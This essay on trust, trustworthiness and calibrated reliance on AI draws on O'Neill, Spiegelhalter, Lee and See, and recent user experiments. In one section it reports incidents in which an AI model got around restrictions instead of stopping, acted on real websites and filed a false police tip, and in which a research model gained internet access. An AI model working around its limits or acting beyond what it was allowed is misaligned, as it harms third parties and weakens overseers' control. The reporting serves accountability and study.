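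The phrase "reliable, fair and transparent" could replace "trustworthy", and would let a buyer see which of the three qualities a system lacked. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 ethics guidelines and related documents from governments, companies and research bodies. The documents linked trustworthiness to robustness, privacy, economic growth, environmental well-being and much else, but no one principle appeared in all of them. They rarely covered what to do when principles conflict, so a developer could choose whichever suited it. She concludes that "trustworthiness" risks becoming a buzzword, and that society may need institutions of distrust, such as mandatory audits, more than it needs additional trust in AI.

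### What divides the two sides

Both sides could agree on every fact about how an AI system works and still disagree about whether to call it trustworthy. None of these authors claims that today's systems have goodwill. They disagree about the first premise in Zanotti and colleagues' summary, that deserving trust requires motives or moral responsibility. Ryan, Hatherley and Bryson defend something like it. Simion and Kelp reject it for everyone, and Zanotti and colleagues reject it for AI alone.

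O'Neill's principle applies whichever side is right. A doctor deciding whether to use a diagnostic system has to find out how often it is wrong, on which patients, and whether the people who supplied those figures are honest. She needs the same evidence whether she trusts the system or only relies on it. The choice of word matters more for responsibility, because people who call the system itself trustworthy may forget to ask who answers for it, as Ryan and Bryson fear.

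Some authors look for a middle position. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that trustworthy AI consists of reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can still treat a group unjustly even if every part works as it should. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, come nearest to O'Neill. They model trust in AI on trust in institutions, and limit it to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts, and comes with public evidence of both. The last condition is stricter than O'Neill's view, because for her a party can be trustworthy without having shown it.

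O'Neill has had a modest influence on this debate. Ryan cites her most. He draws on her book *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) for the point that people can misplace both trust and mistrust, and for a distinction between judging reliability and placing trust. She writes that people judge reliability from past performance but can place trust in someone with a mediocre record. Ryan counts her among those who base trust on a normative commitment. In the passages he quotes, however, she discusses how far trust can go beyond the evidence and does not mention whether the trusted party has feelings.

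Simion and Kelp cite O'Neill's *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* for the idea that in good cases trust matches trustworthiness, and Carter lists it among several works on the subject. Hatherley does not cite O'Neill, and neither do Zanotti and colleagues. Reinhardt cites her Reith Lectures when discussing consent and how transparency can reduce the need for trust or even spread mistrust, but cites other authors on the difference between trust and trustworthiness.

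### Claims about a system and claims made by it

The statistician David Spiegelhalter applies O'Neill's principle to AI more directly. He credits the principle to her in *Trustworthy Algorithms*, the slides for a talk at a machine-learning conference (Spiegelhalter, 2018). In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020), he separates two things people need to judge: the claims developers make about an algorithm and the claims the algorithm makes.

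A company that says its system finds 95% of skin cancers is making a claim about the system. The company can be honest or dishonest in making it, so all three of O'Neill's tests apply. The system itself makes a claim when it reports that a certain mole is 80% likely to be harmless. A statistician can test that claim without settling whether the system means it, by collecting all the moles that received a score of 80% and checking whether about four in five were harmless.

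To test both sorts of claim, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation modelled on drug trials. Researchers test a new drug for safety on a few people, look for signs that it works, compare it with existing treatment in a randomised trial, and watch for side effects once doctors prescribe it. Similarly, they would test an algorithm on stored cases, compare it with human experts, run a controlled trial of whether it helps in practice, and monitor it in routine use. A high score on stored cases means the algorithm has passed only the first phase, though developers often advertise it as if no further testing were needed.

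He also calls for "intelligent transparency", meaning that people can find, understand, use and assess the information they receive. This is close to what O'Neill asks of usable evidence. The drug model suits a system with one task better than a general-purpose system, which people use for thousands of tasks. The developer of a general-purpose system may also replace it within months, so a trial can be out of date before it ends.

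### Two developers' claims about safety

The largest AI developers now publish a good deal about the safety of their own models. The judgements below apply O'Neill's standard of evidence to two examples, but neither she nor any of the authors above makes them. Each judgement depends on who can check the company's claim and what the company risks if the claim is false.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before its release. The company said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

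The figure of 35 seconds is precise, but only someone with access to OpenAI's computers can check how long a halt order takes. A safety case is a better basis for intelligent accountability than a score, because an expert can dispute its reasoning. But this helps the public only if the expert is independent and reports what they find. Internal review may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

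Outsiders have checked one related claim, OpenAI's rating of the cyber risk of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said that this supported the rating. The models' safeguards were off, so the test does not show whether OpenAI's claims about them are true.

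If a safety case is wrong, OpenAI may lose customers and face lawsuits, but other people could suffer much of the harm. If it is deliberately misleading, the company also risks action by the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Companies have good reason to be accurate when an agency can compare their public statements with internal records.

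The best evidence so far may be OpenAI's decision not to release a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and anyone could see that Astra did not come out in October as planned.

In its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These incidents cast doubt on Bryson's claim that people can know how likely a system is to perform its assigned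 task "and only that task".

The owners of the websites can check some of this. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police can compare Anthropic's account with the tip they received. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. But a website's owner may never learn that a visitor was an AI system, so the owners cannot tell whether Anthropic found every incident. The judgement that harm to other people was "minimal" is also Anthropic's own.

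Anthropic had something to lose by publishing the report, so the incidents it described are easy to believe. The report is weaker evidence about anything Anthropic left out, because a company can earn a reputation for candour by admitting small failures and keeping quiet about large ones. A company that did this would lose that reputation if the Federal Trade Commission found out, and might face legal action. The report is a reason to think somewhat better of Anthropic's honesty and somewhat worse of Claude's reliability. An independent auditor could make the evidence much stronger by examining a random sample of the company's logs and publishing an estimate of how many incidents Anthropic had missed.

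## How far should people rely on AI?

Most people who use AI never read a safety case or an incident report. They see an answer and must decide whether to act on it, check it or ignore it. For them, calibrated reliance is a close counterpart to O'Neill's well-placed trust. It means relying on an AI system where it is likely to be right and not where it is likely to be wrong. This aim does not depend on whether a machine can be trustworthy.

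### Calibration and warranted trust

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship had drifted off course for 24 hours, and the crew had not stepped in. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See discuss both cases in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems.

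John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They say it has low resolution when large differences in capability change it only a little, as when someone trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a poor one. Trust is specific when it attaches to one function of a system, or to its performance at a given moment, rather than to the whole. In O'Neill's example, trusting a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the minibus is specific in this sense.

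Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". O'Neill made the same point in almost the same words in 2013. Much of the later research still treats more trust as the goal. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes distrust as a barrier to the use of AI in fields such as medical imaging.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) add, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that a user's trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts an accurate system because its interface looks expensive. Her trust is well placed only by luck, and she would keep trusting the system if it became much worse. To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, secretly degrading the system, and measuring again. If trust does not fall, it was unwarranted.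 O'Neill also rules out this kind of luck by requiring that people base their trust on evidence.

Jacovi and colleagues cite Lee and See, but neither work cites O'Neill. Engineers and computer scientists seem to have independently arrived at an aim similar to O'Neill's, starting from the problems of accidents and machines that people didn't use.

### The same amount of reliance, placed differently

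Two rates measure how well a person places their reliance on an AI system. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that the person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

An invented example shows why it matters where people place their trust. An accountant has 100 expense claims to approve or refuse, and an AI system advises her. Its advice is correct on 95% of the 60 domestic claims but only 40% of the 40 foreign ones. Working alone, she is correct on 75% of each kind. In the table, advice counts as rejected whenever she decides the claim herself.

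| What the accountant does | Right decisions out of 100 | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the AI | 75 | 0% | 100% |
| Always relies on it | 73 | 100% | 0% |
| Relies on it for 60 claims picked at random | 73.8 on average | 60% | 40% |
| Relies on it for the 60 domestic claims | 87 | 11% | 22% |

The accountant gets about 13 more claims right if she relies on the AI for the 60 domestic claims than if she relies on it for 60 random ones, although the amount of reliance is the same. If she knew only the AI's overall accuracy, 73%, she would compare it with her own 75% and decide not to use the AI. She would then get 12 fewer claims right than if she used it for the domestic ones. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about a credit-scoring model that does no better than chance overall but is more often right about some groups of applicants.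 They conclude that users need to know the patterns that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Even the accountant's best policy leaves both rates above zero. She rejects 16 right answers about foreign claims because she cannot tell them from the 24 wrong ones. The table also gives every mistake equal weight, which would be a poor assumption for drug doses.

The best policy changes when the system does. If a new version were right about 80% of foreign claims, relying on it for everything would give 89 right decisions, two more than if the accountant kept deciding foreign claims herself. AI models improve so quickly that people can easily go on distrusting them for faults they no longer have.

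### Explanations persuade more than they inform

The accountant knows which claims are foreign, but people who use a language model seldom have such a clear sign, and developers often offer explanations instead. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 concerned transparency and explainability. Many assumed that explanations would "build trust", but the evidence was limited and mixed.

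Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the assumption on 308 American adults. Participants answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. An imaginary model called Theta advised them. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in mid-2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The rates below are based on how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

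| What came with the answer | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made participants agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree less in both cases and improved calibration, but participants with sources alone still followed more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and a dishonest developer could exploit that trust by adding links.

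The over-reliance rates look alarming partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. A wrong answer from Theta therefore often matched what a participant would have guessed anyway. The differences between the rows are better evidence than any single rate.

Explanations did help when they contained a visible mistake. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and participants followed those answers less often. Readers can notice the contradiction without knowing geography, much as O'Neill can judge the sock shop without knowing how to knit.

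### Stated uncertainty helps only if it is accurate

A developer could instead show users how likely each answer is to be right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Each verdict came with the system's certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open beside it. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. The researchers picked the claims so that high certainty accompanied wrong verdicts as often as right ones.

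Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The certainty percentage swayed them even though, in this experiment, it was no guide to whether the verdict was right. They still did fairly well, using 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Written explanations, including those of why the system was uncertain, made no difference to this.

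Warren and colleagues attribute the result to the documents. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than followed links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The documents were on the same screen, which probably explains much of the difference. But every group in the experiment by Warren and colleagues had the documents, so it cannot show how people would have done without them. "Do more research" is also an easier choice than committing to an answer.

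Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared several ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

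None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Participants who saw a score for each step also checked the web less, even though that display was meant to encourage caution.

The confidence scores themselves may be to blame. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select for good scores, because they wanted to reproduce current practice, in which models are often overconfident when wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when researchers reworded explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A confidence score is a claim that needs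 testing, like the 80% score in Spiegelhalter's approach, before anyone has reason to act on it.

All these experiments used older models, and the three from 2025 and 2026 made half the answers wrong. Today's best models would get many of the same questions right, so people who followed them blindly would make fewer mistakes. But greater accuracy may also make people less watchful for the errors that remain.

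### Could a user act on the guessing figures?

It would be much easier for people to rely on a model to the right degree if it declined to answer questions it could not answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the AA-Omniscience question set to measure how often models guess instead. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of such questions. It reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

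The figures are public and come from outside the companies that make the models, so they meet part of O'Neill's standard for usable evidence, but they are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, though a hurried reader could conclude that 59% of all Astra's answers are false. The number of false answers also depends on how many questions the model fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the other five would give two or three false answers. One that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest would give four or five, despite its much lower rate.

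When Gemini 4 Argon cannot answer a question correctly, it usually declines to answer, so the fact that it has answered is some evidence that the answer is right. An answer from Astra is weaker evidence. Someone who looks up obscure facts could reasonably choose a model on this basis, as long as she also compares how often each model answers correctly. But the figures do not help her recognise a guess, because a guess can look just like a well-founded answer. They also apply to particular versions and effort settings, and many people do not know which ones they are using.

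### What people say and what they do

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, reported that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly. Commentators could take this as a crisis of trust or as proof that people trust AI more than they admit.

O'Neill's criticism of polls applies to both readings, because "AI" is an even broader category than "doctors". Someone may gladly let a chatbot draft an email but refuse to let one diagnose her child. Some employees have to use AI because their employer has built it into their software.

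The survey's questions about checking are more useful. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This suggests that some people rely on AI too much in some tasks, but it does not give a rate of over-reliance, because the survey counts an unchecked spelling correction, which is sensible, together with an unchecked legal citation. To separate good reliance from bad, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them.

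### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

The AI Act addresses over-reliance in Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must supply each system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

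Knowing about a bias is not enough to correct it. Suppose the accountant has been relying on the AI for 60 claims picked at random, and a warning about automation bias makes her rely on it less for claims of every kind. Her score rises from 73.8 to at most 75, even if she gives up the AI completely. To reach 87, she has to learn that foreign claims are the problem. The company, which has a duty to explain the system's limitations, could teach her this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of case.

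Article 14 does not mention under-reliance. An official who overrides every recommendation may comply with the article while making worse decisions than the system would have. It also does not require anyone to measure how often overseers follow wrong output, so a company can offer training and an override button without finding out whether either works.

### Can evaluators judge for users?

Ordinary users cannot run such measurements. The experiments suggest that many also cannot judge the evidence they are shown, and O'Neill's critics would add that judging evidence already takes some trust. A common reply is that independent evaluators can judge it for them. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as gaining trust "by proxy", where an expert examines the system and people who could not do so themselves rely on the expert's opinion. They note that whether the expert deserves trust is then a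 question about trust between people.

Relying on evaluators is an improvement because people can answer O'Neill's questions about an evaluator more easily than about a machine. They can find out who pays the evaluator, whether its earlier findings held up and whether other testers got the same results. They also have to judge only a few evaluators instead of thousands of answers.

Evaluators are most useful to people choosing a system or deciding which tasks to give it, but they cannot advise on each answer. People need results for each kind of case, because a single overall score would have led the accountant to reject a system that could have helped her. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, the test cases must also resemble the ones users will bring, which is difficult to ensure for a general-purpose model.

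Evaluators could also test people and systems together, as Kim and colleagues did, and publish the over-reliance rate alongside accuracy. A buyer might then prefer a slightly less accurate system whose mistakes people notice. Lee and See similarly suggested in 2004 that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice because its operators can understand it.

If no evaluator has tested the relevant kind of case, some users can run a small test themselves. The accountant could give the AI twenty foreign claims from last year whose correct outcomes she already knows. It would probably get about eight right, which is few enough to warn her against relying on it for such claims. A patient asking about a rare drug interaction has no past cases to test the AI on, so she would do better to ask a pharmacist.
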